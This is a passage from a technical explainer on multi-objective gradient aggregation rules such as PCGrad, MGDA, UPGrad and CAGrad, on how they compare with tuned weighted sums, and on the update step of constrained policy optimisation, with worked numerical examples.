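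A similar rule, DualProj, averages the gradients first and then projects the average. That gives (1, 1) for the running pair, with no gain for B. UPGrad projects B's gradient separately before averaging, so B gains 0.5. UPGrad keeps each gradient's influence proportional to its length. A very short gradient therefore can't stall progress on the other objectives as it does in MGDA, though changing an objective's units still changes its influence.

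In the experiments with one objective per image, Quinton and Rey used 1,024 training images from each of six datasets and tuned the learning rate for every rule. UPGrad beat the plain average by 4.5 percentage points on satellite images and by at most 0.4 points on four other datasets, but trailed it by 0.3 points on handwritten digits. PCGrad did much worse with so many objectives, reaching 49.1% on photographs of house numbers, against 69.7% for UPGrad.

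### Reweighting without looking at angles

All of these updates are weighted sums of the gradients, with weights that depend on the angles between them. GradNorm uses only gradient sizes and task progress. Bohn and colleagues describe it as learning the task weights by gradient descent on an extra loss, which encourages gradient sizes that reflect how fast each task is improving. Limarenko and Studenikina (2025) object in *GCond* that gradients of equal size can still point in opposite directions.

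This objection is weak when there are only two objectives. If both gradients have length ℓ and the angle between them is φ, their sum gives each objective a gain of ℓ²(1 + cos φ), which is never negative. With three objectives, the sum can make one of them worse. For example, if all three gradients have length 1 and two of them point in gB's direction, the sum is (−0.41, 1.41), which raises A's loss.

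FAMO (fast adaptive multitask optimisation, 2023) also adjusts only the weights on the objectives. It bases them on how the losses changed after recent steps, so it needs only one gradient per step, however many objectives there are. *DeepMTL2R* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a library of 21 methods for training search rankings, lists FAMO among the methods that manipulate gradients, so the boundary between adjusting weights and manipulating gradients isn't firm.

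Unlike PCGrad, Gradient Vaccine can act even on pairs of gradients that don't conflict. It turns the gradients to align them more closely.

### Why convergence proofs promise so little

*A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* gives one convergence proof that covers several of these rules. It measures the distance from Pareto stationarity by the length of the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients. If the losses are smooth, the gradients are exact, and every update lies in the hull and gives no objective a negative gain, the smallest distance reached in t steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t. This result applies to MGDA, and to UPGrad and Nash-MTL once their updates are rescaled to lie in the hull. It also applies to a run that switches between these rules at random.

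Gradient descent on a fixed weighted sum of the objectives also converges to Pareto stationary points, because wherever the gradient of the sum is zero, the weights satisfy the definition of Pareto stationarity. Guaranteed convergence to these points is therefore no reason to prefer any of these rules to a weighted sum.

Pareto stationary points can also be plainly bad, even for convex losses. Hu and Yu (2025), in *Leveraging Variable Sparsity to Refine Pareto Stationarity in Multi-Objective Optimization*, give an example with four parameters and three losses:

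f₁ = w₀² + w₁², f₂ = w₀² + w₂², f₃ = w₀² + w₃²

The only Pareto optimal point has all four parameters at zero. But at (0, 0, 5, 5), f₁ is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and MGDA stops. The other two losses are both 25, and moving w₂ and w₃ to zero would reduce both to zero without increasing f₁. The gradients don't conflict, so UPGrad would average them and continue.

A fairness experiment in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* shows the same weakness in a neural network. The network predicted people's income, and the objectives were accuracy and two measures of unfairness between groups. DualProj did better than MGDA on all three. Its accuracy was 79.0%, against 75.7% for MGDA, and its unfairness scores were 54.0% and 6.2%, against 61.0% and 7.6%. The same convergence theorem covers both rules.

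Stronger results require convex losses. Quinton and Rey prove that UPGrad's losses converge to the Pareto front if they are smooth and convex, the weights stay bounded, and the front itself meets certain conditions. To their knowledge, this is the first such result for a rule that never conflicts with an objective. Navon and colleagues had already stated that Nash-MTL reaches a Pareto optimal point in the convex case. Their proof assumes that no gradient is a linear combination of the others except at Pareto stationary points, which fails when, for example, two tasks are identical. Neither result extends to neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

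### What noisy gradients do to these rules

If gradients estimated from random batches of data are right on average, so is their sum. The same isn't true of MGDA's update, because the weights depend on the noisy gradients as well. Fernnado, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning*, illustrate this with MGDA's formula for two objectives, in which the weight on A is

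w = (gB − gA)·gB / |gA − gB|²

cut off at 0 and 1. Noise enters the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the average of w over many batches differs from the w for the average gradients.

The effect can be large. Suppose A's gradient is (4, 3) on half the batches and (4, −3) on the other half, so that its average is still (4, 0), and B's gradient is exact on every batch. MGDA's update is (−0.48, 1.21) on the first kind of batch and (0.10, 0.12) on the second. The average update, (−0.19, 0.66), has a gain of −0.77 for A, so MGDA raises A's loss on average, even though with exact gradients it would lower both losses equally. PCGrad's average update changes less, from (2, 3) to (1.64, 2.64), and still lowers both losses.

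PCGrad can still miss the Pareto front when the gradients are noisy. Fernando and colleagues added random noise to the gradients in Liu and colleagues' two-parameter problem, where PCGrad had always reached the Pareto set without noise. PCGrad, CAGrad and a noisy version of MGDA each missed the front from some of the three starting points. *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning* (2023) also reports that PCGrad and CAGrad can miss the front on this problem with noisy gradients.

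The simplest remedy is to keep increasing the batch size, as Liu and Vicente do in their stochastic multi-gradient method. *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (2026) contains an AI-generated proof that, when the batch size grows steadily, this method converges faster than earlier results had established. But larger batches take longer to process, especially in reinforcement learning, where each one requires running the policy more often. They also reduce the error slowly. According to *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update*, earlier work bounded the error in MGDA's direction by a multiple of the square root of the error in the gradients. Reducing the gradient error by a factor of 100 therefore lowers that bound only by a factor of 10.

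Fernnado and colleagues' own method, MoCo, keeps the batch size fixed. It maintains a running average y of each objective's gradient and moves it a little towards each new estimate h:

y ← y − β(y − h)

where β is a small step size. MoCo then computes the weights and the update from these averages. It provably reaches a Pareto stationary point, but the general guarantee is weak: the number of samples needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε¹², so halving the error takes about 4,000 times as many. If the losses are bounded, the best guarantee improves to 1/ε², or four times as many.

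Chen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning*, remove the bias by drawing two independent batches. MGDA's weights depend on inner products between gradients, including each gradient's product with itself, which is its squared length. In the example above, both possible estimates of gA have a squared length of 25, while the true value is 16. MGDA therefore overestimates the length of A's gradient and gives it too little weight. The inner product of estimates from two independent batches is 25 half the time and 7 the other half, which averages 16. Their algorithm, MoDo, uses these products to adjust the weights gradually with a step size γ. At γ = 0 the weights never change, and a large γ makes the method behave like MGDA.

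This allowed Chen and colleagues to study what happens between the two extremes. They split the final error into how far the model is from Pareto stationarity on its training data and how much worse it does on new data. They also tracked how close each update was to MGDA's ideal direction. Adjusting the weights quickly keeps updates close to that direction, but it can make the model do worse on new data. In a two-objective toy problem, MGDA reached the training data's Pareto front from every starting point, while fixed weights got stuck from some. But MGDA's solution could have a higher loss on new data than the point where fixed weights got stuck, so avoiding conflict on the training data doesn't guarantee a better model. A carefully tuned γ did well on both training and new data.

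### Time, memory and recent designs

Like PCGrad, the other rules that compare gradients compute and store a separate gradient for each objective, which takes one backward pass per objective. Solving for the weights takes additional time, but Liu and colleagues say that for fewer than ten tasks it usually takes far less than the backward passes.

Navon and colleagues timed the rules on the ten simulated robot tasks of MT10. A training episode took 7.3 seconds with the plain sum, 9.7 with PCGrad, 20.9 with CAGrad and 40.7 with Nash-MTL. Recomputing Nash-MTL's weights only once every 100 steps cut its time to 7.9 seconds, but its success rate fell from 91% to 87%. Liu and colleagues suggest speeding up CAGrad by computing separate gradients for only a random sample of the tasks at each step, which preserves their convergence guarantee.

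Quinton and Rey reduce the memory that UPGrad needs. Its weights depend only on the inner products between gradients, and ten objectives have just 55 of these, counting each gradient's product with itself. Their method accumulates the inner products layer by layer without storing all the full gradients, then computes the weights and runs one more backward pass on the weighted loss. In the experiments with one objective per image, this cut memory use by 87% to 93%.

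Limarenko and Studenikina address noise and cost together. Their method, GCond, averages each objective's gradient over several small batches and only then resolves conflicts, starting with the most opposed pair. A scoring rule picks a "winner" from each pair, mostly by how steadily its gradient has kept its direction since the last update. What happens next depends on the cosine of the angle between the two:

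- Between −0.5 and 0, GCond projects both gradients off each other, more weakly the closer the cosine is to 0.
- Between −0.8 and −0.5, it fully projects the loser and partly projects the winner. The running pair, at −0.71, falls here, and the winner's projection has about 73% of its full strength.
- Below −0.8, it leaves the winner unchanged and fully projects the loser.

An optional safeguard lets the other objective win if one keeps winning. Limarenko and Studenikina chose the thresholds by a search on medical scans, so GCond is a set of tuned rules and doesn't solve a stated optimisation problem. They tested it on networks that fill in hidden parts of images, using two measures of reconstruction error as the objectives and scaling them to increase the conflict. GCond had lower error on both measures than PCGrad, CAGrad, GradNorm and a weighted sum, on the scans and on ordinary photographs,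 and a faster variant halved the computing time. The tests used only two objectives, so they don't show how well the pairwise procedure works with many.

The table compares the rules when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

| Rule | What it solves at each step | Two exactly opposed gradients | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCGrad | No single problem; projects conflicting pairs in turn | Stops | One backward pass per objective |
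| MGDA | Largest minimum gain, with a charge for length | Stops | The same, plus a small problem for the weights |
| CAGrad, c < 1 | Largest minimum gain near the average gradient | Follows the average more slowly, harming one objective | As for MGDA, but can sample objectives |
| Nash-MTL | Largest product of gains | Has no solution; weights grow without limit as opposition nears | Highest of those timed, unless it reuses weights |
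| UPGrad | Nearest harmless vector to each gradient, then the average | Stops | One small problem per objective; can avoid storing all gradients |
| GCond | No single problem; applies thresholds to the cosine | Follows the winner, harming the loser | Several batches per update; one averaged gradient per objective |

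## Does editing gradients beat a well-tuned weighted sum?

All the rules so far amount to choosing new weights for the gradients at every step. A developer can instead choose the weights once, or just add up the losses, and use the saved computing time for tuning. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, studies that tuned both methods carefully have mostly found no advantage in editing gradients. The evidence from robotics is more mixed, and in theory there are trade-offs that no fixed weights can reach.

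### The challenge of 2022 and 2023

Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad, MGDA and several other rules with the simplest baseline, a plain sum in which every loss has a weight of 1. They used regularisation with every method. On CelebA's 40 face attributes, they tried three strengths of penalty on large parameters for each method and added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They picked the best model on validation data and scored it on separate test data. No rule clearly beat the plain sum on CelebA, CityScapes or Multi-MNIST, whose images each contain two overlapping handwritten digits. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum on CelebA.

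They also reran Meta-World, the source of PCGrad's largest original gains. They believe the plain sum did badly there because the original experiments did not put the tasks' rewards on a common scale. With normalised rewards, a larger store of past experience and a penalty on large policy parameters, the plain sum matched PCGrad on MT10. On MT50, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. A plain-sum run on MT50 took about 15 hours, and a PCGrad run took more than a week.

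Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested whether gradient rules reach results that fixed weights cannot. For each pair of languages, they trained 54 models to translate English into both, one for each combination of nine data mixes and six learning rates. The mix sets the weights, since a language that supplies 30% of the examples has a weight of 0.3 in the average loss. The best of these models formed a trade-off curve. For French and Chinese, every gradient rule produced results on that curve, and in most runs the weights the rules assigned barely changed during training. Xin and colleagues had used a small model so that the languages would compete for capacity, which should have favoured the gradient rules.

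They disagree with Kurin and colleagues about equal weights. On CityScapes, the scene-labelling loss is about ten times as large as the depth loss, and most of the models with the best trade-offs gave labelling a weight below 0.2. The disagreement may come partly from how the two groups scored models. Kurin and colleagues allowed a different stopping point for each CityScapes measure, so no single model had to do well on all of them.

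Xin and colleagues also show how easily a comparison can go wrong. Published error rates for PCGrad on CelebA run from 8.69% to 10.01%. In their own runs, PCGrad's error was 9.35% on test data and 8.89% on validation data, against 9.23% and 8.73% for a weighted sum. The lowest published figure comes from PCGrad's original paper, which Kurin and colleagues list among those that reported validation results. Xin and colleagues also simulated searches over only three learning rates, each ten times the last, and found that the exact choice of the three affected the results six to seven times as much as the random seed did.

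Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, questioned whether conflict between tasks' gradients needs fixing. They measured the share of gradient pairs that conflicted throughout training. Models with very high shares performed poorly, typically early in training, but below that level the share did not track performance. On CelebA, conflicts became more common towards the end of training while the loss kept falling. Successful training should have this effect, because at the minimum of the sum of two tasks' losses, their gradients are exactly opposed unless both are zero.

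Royer and colleagues then searched for better weights by training 12 models in parallel. Every few epochs (passes through the training data), they replaced the worst models with copies of the best ones and slightly changed the copies' weights. On DomainNet, a set of images in six styles such as photographs and sketches, a small network reached 48.0% accuracy with the weights from this search, 46.8% with equal weights and 42.8% with PCGrad. They point out that the gradient rules were not designed for one task across several kinds of image. On CelebA, a similar search reached 91.28%, CAGrad 91.27%, equal weights 91.23% and PCGrad 91.18%. These differences are too small to show which method is best.

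### PCGrad as a form of regularisation

If PCGrad doesn't find better trade-offs, its apparent gains need another explanation. Kurin and colleagues suggest that it reduces overfitting. They prove that PCGrad multiplies each task's gradient gᵢ by

1 + Σⱼ dⱼᵢ

where the sum runs over the other tasks and each dⱼᵢ lies between 0 and |gⱼ|/|gᵢ|. In the running example, where gA = (4, 0) and gB = (−1, 1), A's factor can be at most 1.35 and B's at most 3.83. The actual factors are 1.25 and 3.

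With three or more tasks, the random order of the projections makes PCGrad resemble random loss weighting, which draws new weights at random at each step. This noise tends to lead training to flatter minima, where models may overfit less. PCGrad can also stop before the summed loss reaches its minimum, as it does when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Stopping early is a standard way to limit overfitting.

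To test this reading, Kurin and colleagues removed dropout and the penalty on large parameters from the CelebA experiment. The plain sum then quickly drove every task's training loss towards its minimum and overfitted. The specialised rules overfitted later, much as the plain sum did with a penalty on large parameters. Stopping the plain sum early was enough to match their performance. So the difficulty on CelebA was doing well on new data, whereas the "tragic triad" is meant to explain why training losses fall slowly. Kurin and colleagues offer regularisation only as a partial explanation.

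A translation experiment by Xin and colleagues counts against the idea that gradient rules have a general regularising effect. The experiment used 41 million examples for French but only 610,000 for Romanian, so a model could easily overfit on Romanian. A mix of about 30% Romanian and 70% French gave the best test results in both languages. The gradient rules produced nearly equal weights and did significantly worse on new data.

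### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

A weighted sum can miss parts of a Pareto front that isn't convex. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows that this happens even in a linear network where k prediction tasks share a hidden layer of q units. If q is at least k, every task can reach its lowest loss at once, and the choice of weights makes no difference. If q is smaller, the tasks compete for the hidden units. For q = 1 and q = k − 1, the paper proves that the achievable results form 2^(k−1) curved surfaces. Where these surfaces cross, there can be Pareto optimal points that no weighted sum selects.

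Suppose three tasks share one hidden unit, and the best possible predictions for the three tasks are the vectors (2, 0, 1), (−1, √3, 1) and (−1, −√3, 1), respectively. The unit can represent only one direction, s, which has length 1. Representing s lowers each task's loss by the square of the inner product between s and that task's vector.

- A balanced choice, s ≈ (0.45, 0.77, 0.45), lowers all three losses by 1.8. It is Pareto optimal.
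- Three lopsided choices each lower two of the losses by 3 and leave the remaining one unchanged.

Each loss falls by an average of 2 across the three lopsided choices. For any set of weights, at least one lopsided choice therefore has a better weighted total than the balanced one, so a weighted sum never selects the balanced one.

For q = 1, Hu and colleagues show that the whole front lies on a single surface exactly when the signs of some of the tasks' vectors can be flipped so that no pair has a negative inner product. This is always possible for two tasks, but not for the three above, because every pair has an inner product of −1 and any choice of flips leaves at least one pair negative.

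This result limits weighted sums, but it doesn't show that PCGrad would find the balanced point. Hu and colleagues do report that, on a real dataset, specialised rules found balanced solutions that weighted sums could not. But minimising the largest of the three losses would select the balanced choice without editing gradients. Hu and colleagues also propose randomisation. In the example, using one of the three lopsided models at random would lower every loss by 2 on average, which beats the balanced model. The problem also disappears in a network wide enough to fit every task.

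### Supervised comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) compared ten specialised methods against equal weights and against the best of 20 sets of fixed weights. They used CityScapes, NYUv2 (indoor scenes) and NuScenes, a much larger driving dataset on which one run takes 156 hours. The table shows the average change in performance relative to a separate network for each task. FairGrad is a newer gradient rule.

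| Method | NuScenes | CityScapes | NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −1.1% | −10.6% | −1.0% |
| PCGrad | −4.4% | −10.1% | +1.0% |
| FairGrad | −0.7% | −0.7% | +6.4% |
| AutoScale | +0.4% | 0.0% | +5.7% |
| Best of 20 weight settings | +0.4% | +1.4% | +6.7% |

The best fixed weights beat PCGrad on all three datasets, and equal weights were a poor baseline on CityScapes. FairGrad came close to the best fixed weights on NYUv2, so PCGrad's weak result doesn't mean that every gradient-editing method performs poorly. The weight search also benefited somewhat from luck, because its result is the best of 20 runs.

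AutoScale finds weights within a single run. Yang and colleagues had noticed that weights that perform well make the tasks' weighted gradients similar in size. Such weights also give the matrix of gradients a low condition number, which means that no combination of tasks dominates the rest. AutoScale estimates weights with such properties during the first fifth of training, then keeps them fixed. The version in the table is designed to give a low condition number, and on NuScenes it took less than half as long per step as PCGrad.

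Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIMS*, change how the losses are combined. They take the logarithm of each loss, so multiplying a loss by ten only adds a constant and leaves its gradient unchanged. Training then reduces the largest proportional improvement that another parameter setting could give every task at once. They prove that only a logarithm makes this measure independent of the losses' units. On CityScapes, the relative depth error fell from 41.3 with equal weights to 24.9 with SIMS, while labelling quality fell only from 88.2 to 87.9. Multiplying the losses together instead of adding them, a much older idea, reduced the depth error to 25.9. The experiments compared SIMS with other ways of combining losses and with other network designs, so they do not show how it compares with PCGrad or CAGrad.

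Some evidence from supervised learning favours editing gradients. In *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained models to write chest X-ray reports while also learning tasks such as classifying diseases. They replaced fixed weights with CAME-Grad, which finds an update much as CAGrad does, makes it at least as long as the original weighted gradient, and then blends the two. Across eight existing models, the clinical accuracy of the reports rose by an average of 2.3% on one dataset and 1.9% on another. The baseline used preset weights, so better weights might have closed some of the gap. CAME-Grad also lengthens the update, so its gains don't come purely from a better direction.

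### A larger test in robotics

Xin and colleagues left open whether their findings apply to reinforcement learning. In *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Meta-World in a simulator that can run thousands of copies of a task at once, and added 20 obstacle-course tasks for a four-legged robot. Their baseline was plain multi-task training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They ran each method with ten random seeds.

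| Method | MT10 success (95% interval) | MT50 success | Hard obstacle courses, progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 87.0–88.0% | 63.3% | 54.5% |
| PCGrad | 83.2–88.3% | 59.7% | 56.0% |
| CAGrad | 79.2–86.3% | 67.7% | 55.9% |
| FAMO | 82.5–91.6% | 74.5% | 55.6% |
| PPO with a separate output layer per task | 81.4–88.2% | 74.0% | 49.7% |
| PPO without a critic | 88.3–94.0% | 74.5% | Not reported |

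Joshi and colleagues conclude that gradient methods can match or outperform plain training in every setting. The best of the three methods in each setting did so, but not every method did. PCGrad trailed plain PPO on MT50, and CAGrad trailed it on MT10. The largest gain came from FAMO, which only reweights the tasks. On the obstacle courses, the differences between plain PPO and the three methods were all small. The study did not include a baseline with tuned fixed weights.

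Joshi and colleagues found conflicting gradients in PPO's critic, the network that estimates the total reward to expect from each situation, but no similar conflict in its policy network. They attribute this to Meta-World's detailed reward functions, which give different tasks different reward distributions and gradient sizes. When they removed the critic and instead used the total reward that the robot actually collected, success on MT50 rose by 11 points, as much as with FAMO. This suggests that the critic's difficulties reduced success more than any conflict between the skills themselves.

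### What explains the disagreement?

Differences in scale explain much of the advantage of gradient editing over a plain sum. With normalised rewards, a plain sum matches PCGrad on Meta-World, and the weights that work well on images are those that even out gradient sizes. PCGrad corrects scale only as a side effect of resolving conflicts between gradients. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026), a study of models that both interpret and generate images, points out that PCGrad leaves nearly perpendicular gradients almost unchanged, so any imbalance in their sizes remains.

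Adam evens out differences in gradient scale between parameters, but not between tasks that share a parameter, because it rescales only the combined gradient. If A's gradient for a shared parameter is 40 and B's is −1, Adam rescales their sum of 39, and the parameter still moves in the direction that reduces A's loss. The experiments fit this account. Chen and colleagues trained with Adam, and equal weights still gave the worst average result of all the methods they tried for combining losses. Xin and colleagues found no benefit from editing gradients, whether they used Adam on translation or gradient descent with momentum on CelebA. So the choice of optimiser probably doesn't explain why studies disagree.

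Adam can even make an edited update harmful. In the running example, if recent gradients have been three times as large for the second parameter as for the first, Adam turns PCGrad's update of (2, 3) into a multiple of (2, 1), and a small step in that direction raises B's loss. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) checks whether the optimiser preserves an edited direction in networks trained to satisfy physical equations.

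Differences in scale can cause more problems in reinforcement learning, because rewards differ between tasks and the critic has to fit all of them. The angle between gradients may still be the wrong thing to measure. In *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) divided sets of control tasks into groups and trained a separate policy for each group. Grouping tasks by an estimate of how well they would train together worked at least 16% better than grouping them by the similarity of their gradients.

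The number of tasks matters indirectly. More tasks means more competition for a network's capacity, and the gaps that Hu and colleagues describe can appear under that competition. Weights also become harder to tune, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Both effects should favour rules that adapt automatically, and CAGrad and FAMO did beat plain training on MT50 but not clearly on MT10. But PCGrad brought no clear gain on CelebA's 40 tasks and had a lower average than plain training in the newer MT50 test.

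Going by the time per step, the 20-run weight search on NuScenes took nearly eight times as much training time as one run of PCGrad. A developer with time for only one run can't search for the best weights and has to choose between equal weights, a gradient rule and a method such as AutoScale. Searching on a smaller model can save time, because Royer and colleagues found that the ranking of different weights changed little with model size.

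Gradient rules also slow training. In Xin and colleagues' translation experiments, computing a separate gradient for each task cut training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. A model four times as deep, trained on a weighted sum, ran at roughly that slower speed and gave better trade-offs between the two languages across the whole range.

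## How does constrained policy optimisation keep each update within a limit?

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) maximises a reward while keeping each cost within its limit. Before every update, it estimates how small changes to the policy would affect the reward and the costs. It then makes the change with the highest estimated reward among those that keep every estimated cost within its limit. Achiam and colleagues wanted the limits to hold throughout training, not only at the end, because a robot learning by trial and error can do damage while still learning.

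### Predicting the effect of an update

CPO has to judge a new policy π′ from data that the current policy π collected. An exact formula connects their expected total rewards:

J(π′) − J(π) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ), with situations s from ρ′ and actions a from π′

Here E is an average, A is the advantage under the current policy, and ρ′ is the distribution of situations the new policy visits. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one.

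CPO accounts for the new policy's action choices by reweighting recorded actions. If π′ is 1.5 times as likely as π to take a recorded action, CPO multiplies that action's advantage by 1.5. It can't easily do the same for situations, because ρ′, the distribution of situations that the new policy visits, is unknown until that policy runs. CPO therefore replaces ρ′ with ρ, the distribution for the current policy.

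Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. Let D(s) be half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in situation s. If one policy picks each of two actions half the time and the other picks them 57% and 43% of the time, D is 0.07. The proof has two steps:

- Small differences in behaviour add up over time. Summed over all situations, the absolute difference between ρ′ and ρ is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average of D(s) over the situations in ρ.
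- In any one situation, the new policy's actions have an average advantage of at most ε in absolute value. So the error in the average advantage is at most ε times the difference between ρ′ and ρ.

Dividing by 1 − γ, as the exact formula does, gives a bound on the error in the total reward:

2γε / (1 − γ)² · E[D(s)], with s from ρ

The same bound holds for each cost, using that cost's own advantages. CPO extends trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which has no limits on costs. CPO's bound uses the average D(s), which can be estimated from situations sampled with the current policy, whereas the earlier bound behind TRPO used the largest D(s) in any situation, which can't be determined from a sample.

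### The problem that CPO sets itself

From this bound, Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that never lowers the reward and never breaks a limit, provided that training starts from a feasible policy. The update penalises changes to the policy by subtracting a worst-case amount from the estimated reward and adding one to each estimated cost. But these penalties are very large when γ is close to 1. Suppose that γ is 0.99, ε for the cost stays at 0.1, and the policy is 1 unit under its limit. An update that leaves the estimated cost unchanged could have an average KL divergence of at most 0.0000005, so training would barely change the policy.

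CPO drops the penalties and relies on a trust region instead:

maximise E[A(s, a)]

subject to J_i(π) + E[A_i(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d_i for every cost i, and an average KL divergence of at most δ

The situations now come from ρ, and A_i is the advantage for cost i. Achiam and colleagues set δ to 0.01, about 20,000 times the divergence that the penalties allowed. With two equally likely actions, this limit lets the policy raise the probability of one to about 57%.

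### One step in numbers

This problem is still too expensive to solve exactly for a neural network. For a small change x in the parameters, CPO approximates the reward and the costs by straight lines and the KL divergence by a quadratic. The divergence needs a quadratic because both it and its slope are zero at the current policy. With one limit, the approximate problem is to

maximise g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

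where g is the gradient of the reward, b is the gradient of the cost, and c is the current cost minus its limit. The matrix H, known as the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly a change in the parameters changes the policy's behaviour. Since training now raises a reward instead of lowering a loss, the step goes along g and not against it.

CPO finds the step by solving the dual, an equivalent problem in which the unknowns are prices. The price of the limit is ν and the price of the trust region is λ. For given prices, the best step is

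x = H⁻¹(g − νb) / λ

and the right prices, with λ positive and ν at least zero, minimise

(g − νb)ᵀH⁻¹(g − νb) / (2λ) − νc + λδ

The dual has two unknowns with one limit and m + 1 with m limits, regardless of how many parameters the network has. The paper prints the dual's last term as λδ/2, which matches a trust region defined without the factor of ½. Using that term with the problem above would give a shorter step, with only half the permitted KL divergence.

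Suppose H is the identity matrix, g = (4, 0), b = (1, −1), δ = 0.01 and the policy is at its limit, so c = 0.

1. The vector g − νb is (4 − ν, ν). Its squared length is smallest at ν = 2, where it is 8.
2. That leaves 4/λ + 0.01λ to minimise, which gives λ = 20.
3. The step is (2, 2)/20 = (0.1, 0.1).

This step raises the estimated reward by 0.4 and leaves the estimated cost unchanged. The table shows how the step depends on the policy's starting cost.

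| Starting cost | ν | Step | Change in reward | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 below the limit | 0 | (0.141, 0) | +0.57 | +0.14 |
| 0.1 below | 0.85 | (0.137, 0.037) | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| At the limit | 2 | (0.1, 0.1) | +0.40 | 0 |
| 0.1 above | 3.15 | (0.037, 0.137) | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| 0.3 above | None (recovery step) | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.40 | −0.20 |

As the slack shrinks, the price rises from zero and the step turns away from the reward gradient.

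### A projection on one side only

When the policy is at its limit and H is the identity matrix, g − νb is the projection of the reward gradient off the cost gradient. *CSPO* (2026), which restates CPO's update, describes such a step as following the boundary of the cost constraint. The numbers match the running example from the earlier sections. The direction that lowers the cost, −b = (−1, 1), corresponds to gB, and projecting the reward gradient (4, 0) off it again gives (2, 2).

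PCGrad would also project (−1, 1) off the reward gradient, for a total of (2, 3). Scaled to the same length as CPO's step, this update raises the reward by 0.31 and lowers the cost by 0.04, whereas CPO raises the reward by 0.40 and leaves the cost unchanged. PCGrad gains less reward because it treats low cost as a second objective and keeps lowering the cost, while CPO gives up only as much reward as the limit requires.

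The two methods differ more when the policy is far above its limit. CPO then moves along (−1, 1) without projection, even though this lowers the reward. PCGrad would still remove the part of the cost step that harms the reward. CPO therefore gives up reward when the limit requires it, but never alters the cost step to protect the reward. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes a later method, PCRPO, that projects both gradients when they conflict, as PCGrad does.

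Uchibe and Doya's older rule also projects only the reward gradient, but not until the policy has reached a limit. If the policy in the example were 0.1 below its limit, their rule would follow the reward gradient without projecting it, and a step as long as CPO's would raise the cost by 0.14, past the limit. CPO accounts for the remaining slack, so its step turns away from the reward gradient just enough to end at the limit.

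For a real policy, H is not the identity matrix, and CPO uses H to define lengths and angles when it projects. If H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the policy's behaviour is more sensitive to the first parameter. When the policy is at the limit, the constraint's multiplier falls to 0.8. The step shrinks to about (0.063, 0.063) because the same change in the parameters uses more of the trust region.

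### Conjugate gradients and the line search

The policy network for the humanoid robot in Achiam and colleagues' experiments has about 9,000 parameters, so H has about 81 million entries. Inverting it at every update would be far too slow. CPO only needs the vectors H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b, and it approximates them with the conjugate gradient method, as TRPO does. To find H⁻¹g, the method solves Hy = g for y. It improves its guess along a series of directions, chosen so that a new improvement doesn't undo the earlier ones. It only has to multiply H by vectors, which a program can do without constructing H. With a single limit, a formula then gives λ and ν from c, δ and three inner products: gᵀH⁻¹g, gᵀH⁻¹b and bᵀH⁻¹b.

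The straight-line and quadratic approximations may be inaccurate at the far end of the step. CPO therefore finishes with a backtracking line search, which recomputes the estimated cost and the KL divergence for the proposed policy without these approximations. If either is too high, it shortens the step and tries again. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the same procedure in TRPO, which also requires a higher estimated reward and keeps the old policy if no step passes. According to *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), without the line search the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined performance.

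The line search checks an update by reusing the data that the current policy collected, so it can't detect a cost that arises only in situations the new policy will visit more often. It also can't correct for a batch that happens to contain too few costly events.

Shortening the step may not help either. At the limit, the step (0.1, 0.1) runs along the boundary of what the straight-line estimate permits. If the estimated cost curves upwards in that direction, even a short step slightly exceeds the limit, so the search can accept a step only if it tolerates small violations. Wagner and colleagues report that in difficult environments, CPO is often severely restricted in the directions it can move, or its steps shrink to almost nothing, so it learns slowly.

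### The recovery step

Approximation errors can leave the policy above its limit. If the excess is small, the usual calculation still works and brings the estimated cost back to the limit, as in the fourth row of the table. But if no step inside the trust region can bring it back, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that lowers the estimated cost the most:

x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) · H⁻¹b

In the example, this happens when the cost is more than 0.2 above the limit, and the step is (−0.1, 0.1). A line search follows, as before. Achiam and colleagues justify this direction on the grounds that the ordinary step approaches it as the set of permitted steps shrinks to a point. The switch is therefore smooth, and at an excess of exactly 0.2 the ordinary calculation also gives (−0.1, 0.1).

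Ignoring the reward can do lasting harm when the limit is zero. Wagner and colleagues give an example with two situations. Taking action a in the first leads to the second, which the policy must reach to earn the reward. In the second situation, action a may incur a cost, while action b is safe. The best policy takes a and then b, which earns the full reward at no cost.

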